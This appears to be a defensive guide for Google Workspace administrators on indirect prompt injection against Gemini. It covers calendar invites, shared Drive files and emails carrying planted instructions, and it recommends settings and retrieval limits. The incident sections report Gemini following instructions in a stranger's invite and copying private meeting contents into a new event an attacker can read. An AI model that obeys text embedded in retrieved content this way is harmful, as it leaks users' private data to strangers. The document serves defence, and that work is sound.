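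Miggo's attack also starts with an invitation, but the instructions are in the description, the free-text field normally used for the agenda, so the title can look ordinary. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains that Gemini reads events in full, including descriptions and attendees, to answer questions about a user's schedule.

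SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes three stages. First, the attacker sends an invitation with a planted description, which stays in the calendar. When the user later asks Gemini a routine question about the schedule, Gemini reads that description along with the other events. It then summarizes the user's meetings, creates a new event and puts the summary in its description. Meanwhile, the user gets a harmless answer, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

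The planted text passed Google's checks for malicious prompts, according to Miggo, because it looked like something a user might plausibly ask for.

The attack therefore needed one question from the user and no thank-you afterwards, though SecurityWeek describes it as working "without user interaction".

#### Why the data needed no outside server

In GeminiJack and the Nassi study, a browser had to contact the attacker's server, but in Miggo's attack the data never leaves Google Calendar. Gemini writes it to the victim's calendar, as users often ask it to, and the attacker reads it there with whatever access he has.

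Because the attack uses no outside images or links, blocking images and checking links don't stop it. On the company's network, the traffic looks like an employee using Google Calendar. After Gemini has followed the instruction, the theft can be stopped only if Google makes Gemini ask before it creates an event or the company limits who can see the details of its calendars.

The attack leaves better evidence than GeminiJack did. The new event stays in the victim's calendar until someone deletes it, which view-only access doesn't allow. An administrator who suspects past abuse could look for events that have long descriptions and that their owners don't remember creating.

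#### Who could read the new event

TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* quotes Miggo as saying that the attacker could see the event "in many enterprise calendar configurations". SiliconANGLE writes "some" rather than "many". The configurations affected can be worked out from Google's sharing settings.

Google gives administrators one calendar-sharing setting for colleagues and another for outsiders. The internal setting is a default, which employees can change for their own calendars. It can share nothing, only free and busy times, or all information. The external setting is an upper limit. It can allow outsiders to see only free and busy times, to see all details except those of private events, or to see everything and make changes. Employees can also mark a single event as private, so that only people who can make changes to the calendar can see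 the event's details, according to Google's *Change the visibility of events or tasks on your calendar*.

Gemini's summary bypasses that last protection by copying the contents of private events into a new event that isn't marked as private. The table shows the results, assuming that the new event has the calendar's default visibility and that an outsider already has whatever access the setting allows.

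| Attacker | Calendar sharing | What he sees of the new event | What he gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Free/busy only | "Busy" | Nothing |
| Colleague | All information | The summary | The contents of private events |
| Outsider | Free/busy only | "Busy" | Nothing |
| Outsider | All information, without changes | The summary | The contents of private events |
| Outsider | All information, with changes | The summary | Nothing new, since he can already see private events |

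A company that lets colleagues see all details of each other's calendars is vulnerable to attacks by its own staff, even if it shows outsiders almost nothing. This arrangement is common, and Salesforce's *Manage Google Calendar*, a training module for administrators, has them confirm both settings. In such a company, a stranger who sends the invitation sees only that the victim is busy. The attack instead benefits a colleague curious about a private meeting, such as a dismissal or a job interview, or an outsider who has taken over a colleague's account.

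TechRadar reports that Gemini added the attacker to the new event. Guests can normally read an event's description regardless of how the owner shares the calendar, so if the report is right, any outsider could have received the summary. But Miggo would then have had little reason to mention calendar configurations, so it seems more likely that the attack depended on how the calendar was shared. The difference matters a lot to a company assessing the flaw, because an attack that depended on sharing would require an insider.

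#### The fix

SecurityWeek and SiliconANGLE report that Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, without saying how. The most direct fix would be to require the user's approval before Gemini creates an event. A user who had only asked about Tuesday's meetings would have good reason to refuse, especially if the approval request showed the event's description as well as its title.

Google had announced a very similar measure in its reply to Nassi and colleagues, and creating an event clearly involves Workspace data. Perhaps Google didn't consider it risky enough to need approval, or Miggo ran its test before the confirmations reached Calendar. SecurityWeek and SiliconANGLE don't report when the test was run. Either way, an announcement that Google has introduced confirmations "broadly" doesn't specify which actions have one.

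Miggo advises defenders to go beyond blocking keywords and use systems that judge intent and track where data came from. Miggo sells security products, so it has an interest in recommending systems that judge intent. Tracking where data came from is sound advice regardless, because software that records that a stranger wrote an invitation's description can block that description from triggering changes to the calendar, however innocent the wording.

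### The two attacks side by side

| | Nassi and colleagues | Miggo |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Title of an invitation, or subject line of an email | Description of an invitation |
| Trigger | A question about meetings or mail, then an ordinary reply | A question about the schedule |
| Data reached | Six meeting titles; one email subject line | Summaries of meetings, including private ones |
| Exit | A web address that the assistant opened on an Android phone | A new event in the victim's calendar |
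| Fix | More confirmations, better link checks and classifiers | Not described in detail |

Miggo's attack took richer data than the one in the Nassi study, used fewer steps and worked without a phone. Getting the data out was harder, though, because the attacker needed some access to the victim's calendar, whereas the Nassi attack sent data to a web server, which anyone can set up. The better link checks Google introduced after the Nassi study could not have stopped Miggo's attack, because it used no link. The confirmations Google added could have stopped both attacks if they covered opening a web address and creating an event.

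### Phone notifications and the limits of the first fix

SafeBreach's article of June 2026 is the best public evidence on how well Google's fixes for the Nassi study held up. The planted text arrived in a message notification, from WhatsApp or Slack for example, which the user asked Gemini's voice assistant to read out. The old delayed trigger failed in every attempt. A variant worked by making it appear that Gemini had asked permission for an action and the user had agreed, when the user had understood only a different, harmless question. SafeBreach found this gap by trial and error and reported it to Google on 17 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Google's statement on the earlier fixes. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier now stopped the attack, and SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* also dates the patch to mid-November.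 The new link checks seem to have held up better. SafeBreach could still make Gemini open some web addresses, but apparently not ones with extra parameters, which are a common way to carry data out. It doesn't list the theft of emails or meetings among the effects it achieved again.

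## Checking what outsiders can place in Drive, Calendar and Gmail

The invitations that manipulated Gemini reached victims because Google Calendar accepts invitations from strangers, and the GeminiJack document arrived because Drive accepts files from strangers. An administrator can check both, along with what Gmail accepts from outsiders, in an afternoon. These settings determine only whether a planted item arrives, but whether Gemini reads it depends on retrieval and permissions, which need a separate check.

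### Files from strangers in Drive

Anyone with a Google account who knows an employee's email address can normally share a file with her. The file appears in her Drive under "Shared with me" without her having to accept it.

Spam filtering gives some protection. Google's *Create and manage trust rules for Drive sharing* says that Drive "tries to block" outsiders from sharing spam or phishing, but doesn't give a success rate. A planted instruction may not look like either. For example, a document called "Spring delivery schedule" that contains no links and asks its reader for nothing has few signs of spam for a filter to detect.

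If the stranger instead opens a file to anyone with the link and emails her the link, the file normally stays out of the employee's Drive until she opens it. Link sharing therefore requires a click, although the email containing the link is itself a zero-click route.

Shared drives, which belong to a team instead of a person, give outsiders two more ways to place files in Drive. An outsider can add an employee to a shared drive at the outsider's organisation, or the company can admit outsiders to one of its own. According to Google, outsiders with Google accounts can be members of a company's shared drive, with access levels that let them add files. Those files then belong to the company's drive.

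An administrator can block all files from outside the organisation, but Google puts that option under the setting that turns external sharing off. Turning it off also ends outsiders' access to everything the company has already shared with them. Nira's *How To Set Link Sharing Permissions In Google Workspace*, an older guide, shows a separate checkbox for receiving files from users outside the organisation. Turning external sharing off stops users from sharing files outside the company, but outsiders can still share files with them unless the administrator also unticks that box.

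A less drastic setting limits sharing to an allowlist of trusted domains. These must be Google Workspace domains unless the company also allows visitor sharing, which is for people without Google accounts. The administrator can't apply only part of the list to file sharing, so domains added for other purposes are trusted for it too. Google describes the allowlist mainly as a limit on where employees can send files, so administrators may want to check how the options beneath it affect incoming files.

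Drive also puts an "External" label on files that outsiders own or can open, but the label only helps someone who looks at the file. Drive omits the label if one of the company's mailing groups has access to the file, even when that group has outside members.

### Trust rules for incoming files

Several editions of Workspace, including Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, offer trust rules, which replace the setting for external sharing with more precise controls. A rule for incoming files specifies which employees it covers, whose files it applies to, and whether to allow or block those files. To guard against spam and phishing, Google suggests a rule that blocks files from outsiders unless they belong to trusted domains, and recommends applying it to departments that rarely receive outside files.

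The way rules combine can easily defeat the purpose:

- A block overrides an allow. A rule that blocks files from "Anyone with a Google Account" also blocks trusted suppliers, and even colleagues, because that category includes internal users.
- If two rules allow sharing, the broader one wins. A new rule for trusted domains changes nothing while an older rule still admits everyone.
- The option to allow sharing with a warning shows the warning to people who share files, but not to people who receive them.

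Google's two default Drive sharing rules don't clearly cover files that arrive from outside the organisation. Both are active unless the company had already changed the equivalent Drive settings. The first lets employees share and receive files within the organisation. The second lets them share files with anyone who has a Google account, and its only listed trigger is sharing. An administrator can check whether outside files get through by sharing a harmless one from a personal account with a work account, but should wait up to 48 hours after any change, because Drive may enforce a mixture of old and new rules until then.

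### Invitations in Calendar

Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three choices for adding invitations:

- **From everyone:** Calendar adds every invitation that comes directly to the user's address.
- **Only if the sender is known:** Calendar adds invitations from the user's contacts, colleagues and people she has interacted with before. Other invitations arrive only by email.
- **When I respond to the invitation in email:** Calendar adds nothing until she replies, whoever the sender is.

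Even with the first choice, an invitation sent to a mailing group doesn't enter a member's calendar until she responds, so the attacker does better to invite individual addresses.

Google introduced the second choice in July 2022 in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022). It stops complete strangers from putting events in a user's calendar, but according to Techlicious' *Google Calendar is adding scam billing notices to your schedule*, known senders include anyone the user has previously emailed. If that is right, an attacker can email the sales department an ordinary question and, once an employee replies, put events in that employee's calendar.

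#### Which choice is the default

Sources disagree about whether Google Calendar adds strangers' invitations by default. Techlicious and Infobae's *Cómo evitar que un desconocido te llene el calendario del celular* (2026) say that it does unless the user changes the setting. But Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page for a scheduling service, says that the default is to add only invitations from known senders, and Figueiredo, writing for the competing service Zeeg, says this is the default "for some users". Organisations can choose their own defaults, which may partly explain the disagreement. Exame's *Convites desconhecidos no Google Agenda* (2026) reports that Brown University and Mount Holyoke College have made known senders the default for students and staff. An organisation that has never changed the setting should assume that it accepts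 invitations from everyone until it has checked.

Checking the default used to be insufficient because an administrator's choice applies only to new calendars and existing calendars whose owners haven't customised the setting, according to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*. An employee who had chosen "From everyone" years earlier kept it. On 14 August 2026, Google began letting administrators restrict employees' choices. The new control initially permits "From everyone", according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, so it has no effect until an administrator changes it. Changes apply only to future invitations, so a planted event already in someone's calendar stays there.

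#### Why the spam folder doesn't solve this

An invitation travels as an email with a calendar file attached. Infobae reports that under the "From everyone" setting, the event appears even if Gmail has put the email in the spam folder. *Meeting-invite phishing is the latest cybersecurity threat* (Hurley, 2026) describes a similar gap across calendar products, where an event can remain after the recipient has reported or deleted the email.

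Criminals already use this route heavily against people. ConsumerAffairs' *Fake Google Calendar entries give phishing scams a new way* reports that the security company Sublime Security saw calendar-based attacks rise by 1,216% from July to August 2026. Exame gives a rise of about 33,000% from May to September, which Sublime projected from the attacks it monitored. Percentages this large usually mean the starting number was small, and both figures come from one company. They show that attackers routinely get unwanted events into many calendars, but not how often anyone targets Gemini, because these attacks used false bills and links to deceive human readers.

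The known-sender setting closes this gap in Calendar, but Google still delivers the stranger's invitation by email, with its title and description. An assistant that reads both Gmail and Calendar may find the planted text there. The setting therefore helps most when the assistant can read Calendar but not Gmail.

#### Pending invitations and other ways in

Under either of the narrower choices, Calendar has a further setting that lets people with permission to view or edit an employee's events see all her invitations, including those from strangers that she hasn't answered. People who can see only when she is free don't get the details. The setting is useful for a secretary who manages a director's appointments, but it means that a stranger's text may still reach the secretary even if the director has chosen a narrower option. If nobody else manages her invitations, an employee can turn the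 setting off without losing anything useful.

Limiting calendar sharing to free and busy times would have hidden the details of the event in Miggo's attack, but it doesn't stop a planted invitation from arriving.

The invitation setting does not control two other sources of events. Calendar can create events from booking confirmations in Gmail, such as flights and hotel reservations, through what Techlicious notes is a separate feature. A stranger might be able to use it by imitating a booking, though none of the published attacks described above did. JCU's university guide *Blocking Spam Calendar Events* shows how to turn the feature off and warns that Google then prompts the user to turn off Workspace's smart features. Apps with permission to change a calendar can also add events, and Google recommends reviewing those permissions if spam keeps appearing on an Android phone.

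### Messages and attachments in Gmail

Email is the most open of the three routes. Recipients don't have to approve a sender before a message arrives, and a business address that refused mail from strangers would be of little use. Gmail's filters may reject a message or send it to spam if they detect signs such as a forged sender, bulk mailing or dangerous links. A single polite message from a properly registered domain may show none of these signs, even if one paragraph is addressed to an AI assistant.

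Scanning attachments for malware isn't enough to rule out planted instructions, because an instruction in a PDF price list is ordinary text. The spam folder can be considered only a partial barrier until someone has checked whether the assistant searches it.

The Drive settings may also affect email attachments. Google says an administrator can stop outsiders from sharing items with employees, including email attachments, even those uploaded directly from a device. Taken literally, this means a Drive setting could block an ordinary PDF arriving in Gmail, which would surprise many companies. An administrator should therefore email a test attachment from outside before relying on the setting or dismissing it.

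### Blocking a sender

In August 2026, Google added a way to block people in Calendar (Google, 2026). Blocking someone removes the current event and stops new invitations from that person. According to Glow Connect, a support site for schools, the block applies to the whole account, so a blocked person also can't reach the user through other supported Google products. TuttoAndroid's *Google Calendar introduce il blocco degli utenti per fermare spam* (2026) says that users have to block senders without a Google account in Gmail instead.

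Blocking helps with a persistent nuisance but does little against a zero-click attack, because the employee has to notice the attacker first and the attacker can return with a new address. Administrators can't manage these blocks centrally, so each block protects only the employee who sets it.

### The routes compared

The defaults below apply to an organisation that hasn't changed its settings. The administrator should run a test to confirm the defaults for Calendar and incoming Drive files.

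| Route | Default | Acceptance needed | Narrower setting | What the narrower setting breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File shared directly in Drive | It appears in "Shared with me" unless Drive judges it to be spam | No | Accept files only from trusted domains | First files from new partners; files from personal accounts |
| File shared by link | It normally stays outside the employee's Drive until she opens it | Yes, she opens the link | Refuse outside files | Partners' links, along with their other files |
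| Outsider's shared drive | He can add an employee as a member | No | A trust rule on receiving files, which also covers membership | Projects that a partner runs from its own drive |
| Calendar invitation | Probably added from everyone | No | Known senders only | First meetings with customers, suppliers and job applicants |
| Calendar invitation, strictest choice | As above | No | Add only after a reply | Automatic entry of all meetings, including colleagues' |
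| Booking confirmation in Gmail | Calendar may create an event | No | Turn off events from Gmail | Automatic travel entries, and possibly other smart features |
| Email or attachment | Gmail delivers it unless a filter intervenes | No | Accept only approved senders | Enquiries from anyone new |

### A company that needs its suppliers' files

Suppose a manufacturer with 500 employees uses Enterprise Standard. Its 100 suppliers send drawings, certificates and delivery schedules every day, so it cannot refuse outside files. The administrator checks a month of Drive logs and finds that only 40 people, in purchasing and quality control, receive these files. Sixty suppliers use Google Workspace with verified domains, 15 use personal Google accounts, and 25 send email attachments.

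She could proceed as follows:

1. She puts the 40 employees in one group and the 15 personal accounts in another. Trust rules don't admit personal accounts through a domain, but they can admit a group that contains them.
2. She adds the 60 domains to the allowlist. Google made an interface for updating this list automatically generally available in August 2026, so the purchasing system could keep it current.
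3. She creates a rule that lets the 40 employees receive files from the allowlist or from the group of personal accounts. A rule takes effect when any one of its conditions is met, so a single rule can cover both.
4. She deactivates any rule that lets employees receive files from everyone. She doesn't add a general block, because it would override the permission for suppliers.
5. For Calendar, she removes "From everyone" for all 500 employees and makes known senders the default.

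Before the change, anyone with a Google account could place a file in the Drive of any of 500 people. Afterwards, only 15 individuals and people at 60 companies could place files, and only in the Drives of 40 employees.

This causes modest daily inconvenience. Employees can't receive a new supplier's files until the administrator has added the supplier, and the change may take a day or more to apply. Turning on trust rules also cuts employees off from shared drives at organisations that have verified only an email address with Google, not their domain. Purchasing staff need to know about the new Calendar setting because a new supplier's first invitation will stay in their email until they click "I know the sender" and accept it. Later invitations from that person will enter the calendar normally.

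Gmail still accepts mail from strangers for all 500 employees. If the company's assistant reads mail, a stranger can get around the new rules by planting an instruction in an email instead of a file. The rules are still worth having, because a stranger can keep editing a document after sharing it but can't change an email once Gmail has delivered it.

A company without trust rules could collect suppliers' files in one shared drive. In a setup Google describes, the administrator turns external sharing off for the company but on for a separate organizational unit with no members, then assigns the drive to that unit. Suppliers join the drive as members and add their files. Google designed this setup for sending selected files out, but it also keeps incoming files in one place, where an administrator can decide whether an assistant should have access to them. Other outside partners lose access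 to files in the rest of the company, so the setup suits a manufacturer better than a consultancy.

### What limits on outsiders leave open

#### Partners whose accounts someone else controls

An allowlist lets in anyone using an account at a supplier's domain, including an intruder with a stolen password. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 100 suppliers has a 1% chance per year of an intruder taking over an account that deals with the manufacturer. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Calendar has the same weakness because, as Exame points out, a saved contact still counts as known after their account has been hijacked.

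Hurley describes how such a takeover can spread, using the example of Wayne Transports, a company with about 225 email users. Employees clicked links in fake meeting invitations and reached copies of a login page. The attackers could then send messages from familiar company accounts. The company used Microsoft Outlook, but a known-sender rule in Google Calendar would have treated those accounts as known.

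#### Insiders

Calendar treats everyone in the organisation as a known sender, and one of Google's default trust rules lets employees share files with each other, so the limits on outsiders don't stop a dishonest employee from planting an instruction. Trust rules can restrict sharing between departments, which makes sense for payroll or legal files, but restricting it across a whole company would obstruct much of the work people do in Drive.

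#### Outside text in the company's own files

Rules about receiving files check who owns a file, but the danger comes from whoever wrote the text, who is often someone else. If a buyer saves a supplier's attachment to Drive, the copy belongs to her, and she can share it with colleagues like any other internal document. If the company lets a supplier edit a specification, the supplier can plant an instruction in a file the company owns.

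Outsiders can also place text in Drive through online forms. A company might ask potential suppliers to describe themselves in a Google Form and collect the answers in a spreadsheet. Trust rules don't stop people from answering a form unless it asks them to upload a file, so a stranger can type an instruction into the "other comments" box, and it ends up in an internal spreadsheet beside the real answers.

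Since August 2026, Drive's inventory reports have combined direct permissions, group memberships and public links to show more clearly which files outsiders can access. An administrator can use them to find company documents that a supplier might be able to edit. The reports won't identify the buyer's saved attachment or the answers in the spreadsheet if only employees can access those files.

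## Checking what Gemini retrieves and with whose permissions

A planted item that gets past the sharing settings has no effect until an assistant retrieves it. Google explains fairly well where its assistants search, but it says much less about whether they treat a stranger's file differently from a colleague's.

### How Gemini in Workspace chooses its sources

When a buyer asks Gemini in Docs for an update on a supplier, Gemini may answer from the document she has open, from files she names, or from whatever it finds by searching.

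When a user asks a question in the side panel, Gemini can automatically use the open document. The user can name other files by typing "@" or adding them as sources. Google says Gemini prioritizes added files "before it consults other options", so naming one file doesn't exclude the rest. But an older Google help page for the Workspace Labs trial programme describes naming a file as a way to limit the question to that file. It is safer to assume that Gemini can still use other files unless the user also turns off searching.

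Zero-click attacks are possible because Workspace Intelligence, the system that searches for Gemini, can bring up a file the buyer has never noticed. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) presents it as a way to spare users from supplying context with every question. It searches Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat, all of which are on by default. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Drive for research & analysis*, a new conversation in Drive also starts with all four on and web search off. A company that lets outsiders message its employees in Chat therefore has to check Chat as another possible route for an attack.

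Gemini can retrieve files and emails without the buyer opening a conversation with it. An ordinary Drive search can produce a summary drawn from several files. According to Google's *AI Overviews in Drive now generally available* (2026), this feature is on by default wherever Gemini in Drive is on. Gmail search has a similar feature, which finds the most relevant emails and then writes an answer from them. According to Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search*, it is available only in the US and in English, and it doesn't run if the search contains an operator such as "from:".

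Google says AI Inbox, another Gmail feature, makes a to-do list from the user's messages. A model probably has to read those messages to do this, so a stranger's email may reach a model before the user has asked anything. How much harm this could do depends on whether AI Inbox can do more than write a list.

Gemini can also refer back to sources from earlier turns in a conversation, and Google advises starting a new conversation to exclude a source. A planted document retrieved for a question about deliveries might therefore still affect the answer to a later question about salaries.

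#### Turning sources off

Administrators can turn off any of the four sources for the whole company or for one department or group, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*. The change can take up to 48 hours. Gemini then stops searching that source, but it can still read a file that an employee has open or refers to. Google recommends leaving all four on for the best performance, but doesn't discuss planted instructions in that recommendation.

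These switches affect only Gemini in Workspace. The Gemini app, NotebookLM and Workspace Studio, where employees build automated workflows, have separate settings. Google's *Control Gemini sources for Workspace Studio flows* describes a single checkbox that lets Gemini search Workspace content and automatically include data from whatever started the workflow. If an email from a stranger starts a workflow, its text could reach Gemini without anyone asking a question.

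#### Finding out what Gemini read

Gemini lists its sources below an answer, but Google warns that the list may omit a file Gemini used or include one it made up. Drive's log is better evidence. It records an "item content accessed" event for each file that Gemini in Workspace reads to answer a question, according to Google's *Privacy, Security, Data Governance, & Compliance White Paper* (2025). An administrator who finds a suspicious document can search the log for its name.

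### How Gemini Enterprise reaches connected data

Gemini Enterprise's connectors are either indexed or federated (live). An indexed connector copies data into Google Cloud, and Gemini Enterprise searches the copy. A federated connector sends each query to the source and stores nothing. A comparison on Google's developer forum describes indexed search as faster but dependent on synchronization. After an attack, a planted document that someone has deleted from the source may therefore keep appearing in indexed search results until the index syncs.

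Google's current instructions for Drive and Gmail describe live connectors. Google says that when the buyer searches, Gemini Enterprise sends her query to Drive under her own credentials. It does not allow searches under a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. Drive's permissions therefore determine what she can see.

For some other sources, permission checks depend more on the company's setup. A forum reply in *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions* says that Gemini Enterprise doesn't automatically apply an employee's limits to data in BigQuery, Google Cloud's data warehouse. The reply is unconfirmed, but a company that has connected BigQuery can test it by asking Gemini about a restricted table from the account of an employee who lacks access to it. If the reply is right, a planted instruction could reach data that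 the employee isn't allowed to see.

Workspace administrators can also block Gemini Enterprise from accessing any Workspace data. This is useful in companies where a separate cloud team sets up the connectors, because the people who manage Drive and Gmail may not know a connector exists.

### Whether strangers' items are eligible

| Item | Gemini in Workspace | Gemini Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| File shared by an outsider | Probably eligible, though Google doesn't mention outside sharers | Unclear, because Google asks for company-owned files but doesn't say the connector skips others |
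| Unanswered invitation | Probably eligible once it is on the user's primary calendar | Needs a test, though GeminiJack could start from a calendar event |
| Email in the spam folder | Google says it blocks access | Google doesn't say |

**Shared files.** Google's general rule is that Gemini in Workspace can use anything the user has permission to view, which includes files that strangers have shared with them. The closest Google comes to saying so is in a note about schools, where it says that Workspace Intelligence can read files shared with an adult user even if the person who shared them doesn't have the feature. That note is about pupils under 18, so it doesn't confirm that the same applies to files from outsiders.

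The instructions for Gemini Enterprise's Drive connector are harder to interpret. Administrators are supposed to make documents accessible by keeping them in a company-owned shared drive or by making an employee the owner. This could mean that the connector can't find files owned by outsiders, which would stop the simplest version of GeminiJack. It could also be ordinary setup advice about the company's own files. An administrator can check by sharing a harmless file from a personal account and searching Gemini Enterprise for an unusual phrase in it.

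**Invitations.** Gemini in Gmail answers questions only about the user's primary calendar, according to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*. Google doesn't say whether that includes invitations the user hasn't answered. But invitations that Calendar adds automatically are already events on that calendar, and Nassi and colleagues used invitations of this kind.

**Spam.** In its 2025 white paper, Google says it automatically blocks Gemini in Workspace from content it has identified as malicious, "such as spam". This helps only if Gmail recognizes the message as spam. Google doesn't say whether the block extends to a calendar event whose email went to the spam folder.

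Google says only that Gemini Enterprise's Gmail connector sends the query to the Gmail API, which other software uses to read mail. Aaron de Mello, an engineering manager at the email software company Nylas, explains that the API leaves out spam and deleted mail by default. But software can request them with an optional setting or by putting "in:spam" in the query, and Google doesn't say whether the connector does so.

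### The confused deputy problem

The employee's own permissions already cover everything the attacker needs. Google's main assurance about access, that Gemini can't use a file the employee can't open, therefore doesn't stop the attack.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A person gets a program to do something that the program is authorized to do but the person isn't. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a folder that contained billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file because nothing checked whether the user was allowed to write there.

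Gemini is the deputy in this attack, using the buyer's authority to carry out the stranger's request. The access check compares the buyer's permissions with the file, as designed, but doesn't check where the request came from. Noma's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, likewise located the GeminiJack flaw at the boundary between content in the data sources and the model's processing of instructions.

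A stricter check would consider both people. If $E$ is the set of items the employee may read and $S$ is the set the stranger may read, the usual check lets Gemini fetch an item $x$ when $x \in E$. Once the stranger's text could have influenced the request, the safe condition is

$$x \in E \cap S$$

For a stranger, $E \cap S$ contains little apart from his own document, so he would gain nothing. But the rule would also stop the buyer from asking Gemini to compare a supplier's quotation with her department's budget, because the supplier can't read the budget. Comparisons like this are a large part of what the assistant is for, so it would probably be hard to persuade people to accept a rule this strict.

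The buyer's authority also covers more than reading. Google Cloud lists sending and forwarding messages and creating filters among the Gmail connector's actions, and sharing files and moving them to the trash among the Drive connector's. An attacker who can direct these actions can make Gemini change things as well as look them up.

### How ranking brings up the planted document

Google's guide to Workspace Intelligence describes a search in several stages. The system selects which folders and people to check, then searches many sources at once. It searches again if it doesn't find enough, then filters the results. It matches by meaning, so a question about "financial projections" can also find a document called "Q3 Revenue Estimates".

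This helps an attacker, who only has to guess the topic of a question, not its wording. Many topics are easy to guess. For example, finance staff ask about budgets towards the end of the year, and purchasing staff ask about delivery dates all year round.

Ranking also depends on which documents the user recently viewed and whom she works with. Both factors probably lower the rank of a stranger's unopened file, but Google doesn't publish their weights or say that an outside author lowers a file's rank. An intruder in a supplier's account might even benefit if the system recognizes the supplier as someone the user works with.

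Gemini is most likely to retrieve the planted document when the company has few files of its own on the topic. A question about the annual budget may match hundreds of company documents, while a question about a customs rule that changed last week may match only the planted one. A calendar invitation faces even less competition. If the buyer asks what is happening on Thursday, every event that day is relevant, and the attacker chooses the date of his invitation.

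Suppose, for illustration, that 40 employees each run 5 searches a day and that 2% of those searches are on the planted topic:

$$40 \times 5 \times 0.02 = 4 \text{ retrievals a day}$$

That is 20 retrievals in a working week, assuming that all 40 can read the document and that every search on the topic retrieves it. If only a quarter of those searches did, there would still be five a week. If the attacker had shared the document with a single employee, there would be one retrieval every ten working days. Reducing the number of people who can receive a stranger's file therefore slows the attack considerably, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to wait two weeks.

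### Ways to narrow what Gemini retrieves

Google documents the first four measures in the table. The last three are proposals, and the settings for Workspace Intelligence and the Drive connector don't include them. Google may already use something similar internally. After GeminiJack, it changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems, but it didn't publish the technical details.

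| Measure | Status | Effect on the attack | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off a source for Gemini in Workspace | Documented | Gemini no longer finds planted items by searching there | Possibly AI Inbox and overviews (Gmail), scheduling from other apps (Calendar) or Drive projects (Drive) |
| Turn off searching in a conversation | Documented | Gemini uses only open and added files | The employee has to find the files herself |
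| Limit the Drive connector to chosen folders or shared drives | Documented | Gemini Enterprise doesn't search other locations in Drive | Answers leave out files stored elsewhere |
| Restrict copying of sensitive files, or encrypt them | Documented | A planted instruction has less to steal | Gemini can't help with those files |
| Exclude outside authors | Proposed | Strangers' files and emails stay out of the context | Answers leave out quotations, contracts and customers' emails |
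| Mark the origin of each passage | Proposed | None, unless the model or the software acts on the mark | Very little |
| Allow no second search after reading outside content | Proposed | A planted instruction can't make Gemini look for more data | Questions that need a follow-up search fail |

#### Limiting the Drive connector

An administrator can limit the connector to a list of shared drives or folders, or give it a list to exclude. An inclusion list is the closest documented substitute for excluding outside authors. A file that a stranger shares directly with an employee isn't in any of the company's shared drives, so a connector limited to those drives shouldn't find it. A company that collects suppliers' files in one shared drive could leave that drive off the list. An inclusion list doesn't keep out supplier text that an employee has copied into an internal document.

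#### Protecting the data instead

Google says Gemini in Workspace won't retrieve a file for an employee if her company's rules prevent her from downloading, printing and copying it. Administrators can apply such rules automatically to files that Workspace classifies as sensitive. Client-side encryption, in which Google doesn't hold the keys, also keeps Gemini from reading a file. Neither measure stops a planted instruction from reaching the model.

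The copying restriction also has no effect for users who are exempt from it, and those probably include people who handle sensitive data, such as a payroll clerk who needs to copy salary figures. If a planted document comes up in her search, Gemini can still retrieve the payroll for her.

For Gemini Enterprise, administrators can attach a Sensitive Data Protection policy to the Drive or Gmail connector. The policy inspects the data that Gemini Enterprise retrieves and can remove identifying details. It would protect account numbers better than a confidential plan, which may contain nothing the policy detects.

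#### The proposed measures

Excluding content by outside authors would be the most effective of the three against a simple attack, but it would also limit Gemini's usefulness the most. A sales team probably wants to ask mainly about its customers' emails, which Gemini could no longer retrieve. The exclusion might suit a finance or legal team that works mostly from internal files.

Labeling the origin of text would be much less of a burden. The software would label each passage with its author and whether that person belongs to the company. Gemini might still obey instructions in a labeled passage, so the label is more useful if ordinary software uses it to decide what Gemini may do next. The label also has to stay with the text when it is saved elsewhere, or a supplier's attachment that a buyer has saved to Drive would count as internal.

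A ban on second searches would have stopped GeminiJack, but it would conflict with Workspace Intelligence, which is designed to search again when its first results are insufficient. A less strict rule would allow further searches only if their terms came from the employee's question. Gemini could then retry a search that had found too little, but it couldn't search for terms it had read in a stranger's document.

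#### Approximating the ban with current settings

The manufacturer described earlier, where 40 people in purchasing and quality control receive suppliers' files, could get part of this protection now. Its administrator could put those 40 people in a group and turn off all four sources for them in Workspace Intelligence. They could still open a supplier's document and ask Gemini to summarize it, but Gemini wouldn't actively search the company's mail and files while doing so. They might lose AI Inbox and the overviews in Gmail search, and they would have to add internal files by hand to compare them with a supplier's document.

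Even when a source is turned off, Gemini can still consult a specific file that the user refers to. Google doesn't say whether this also applies when the reference comes from the supplier's document instead of the employee's question. If it does, an attacker who knows or guesses the name of an internal file could still get Gemini to read it.

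## Finding instructions that readers cannot see

An employee who checks a supplier's document before asking Gemini to summarize it may not see all the text that Gemini receives. Gemini gets text from the underlying file or message, which can include words that the application draws invisibly or leaves out on her screen.

A zero-click attack doesn't need hidden text, because it works without the victim opening the item. Hiding the text helps the attacker if the victim looks at the item anyway or an administrator later investigates it. Hidden text is also more incriminating, since an honest sender has little reason to hide instructions to an AI assistant, for example in white text on a white background.

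### White type and hidden HTML

Most emails use HTML, so a sender can hide words by making them white or transparent, shrinking them to size zero, or placing them beyond the edge of the window. The mail program then shows a blank space, but the words are still in the message.

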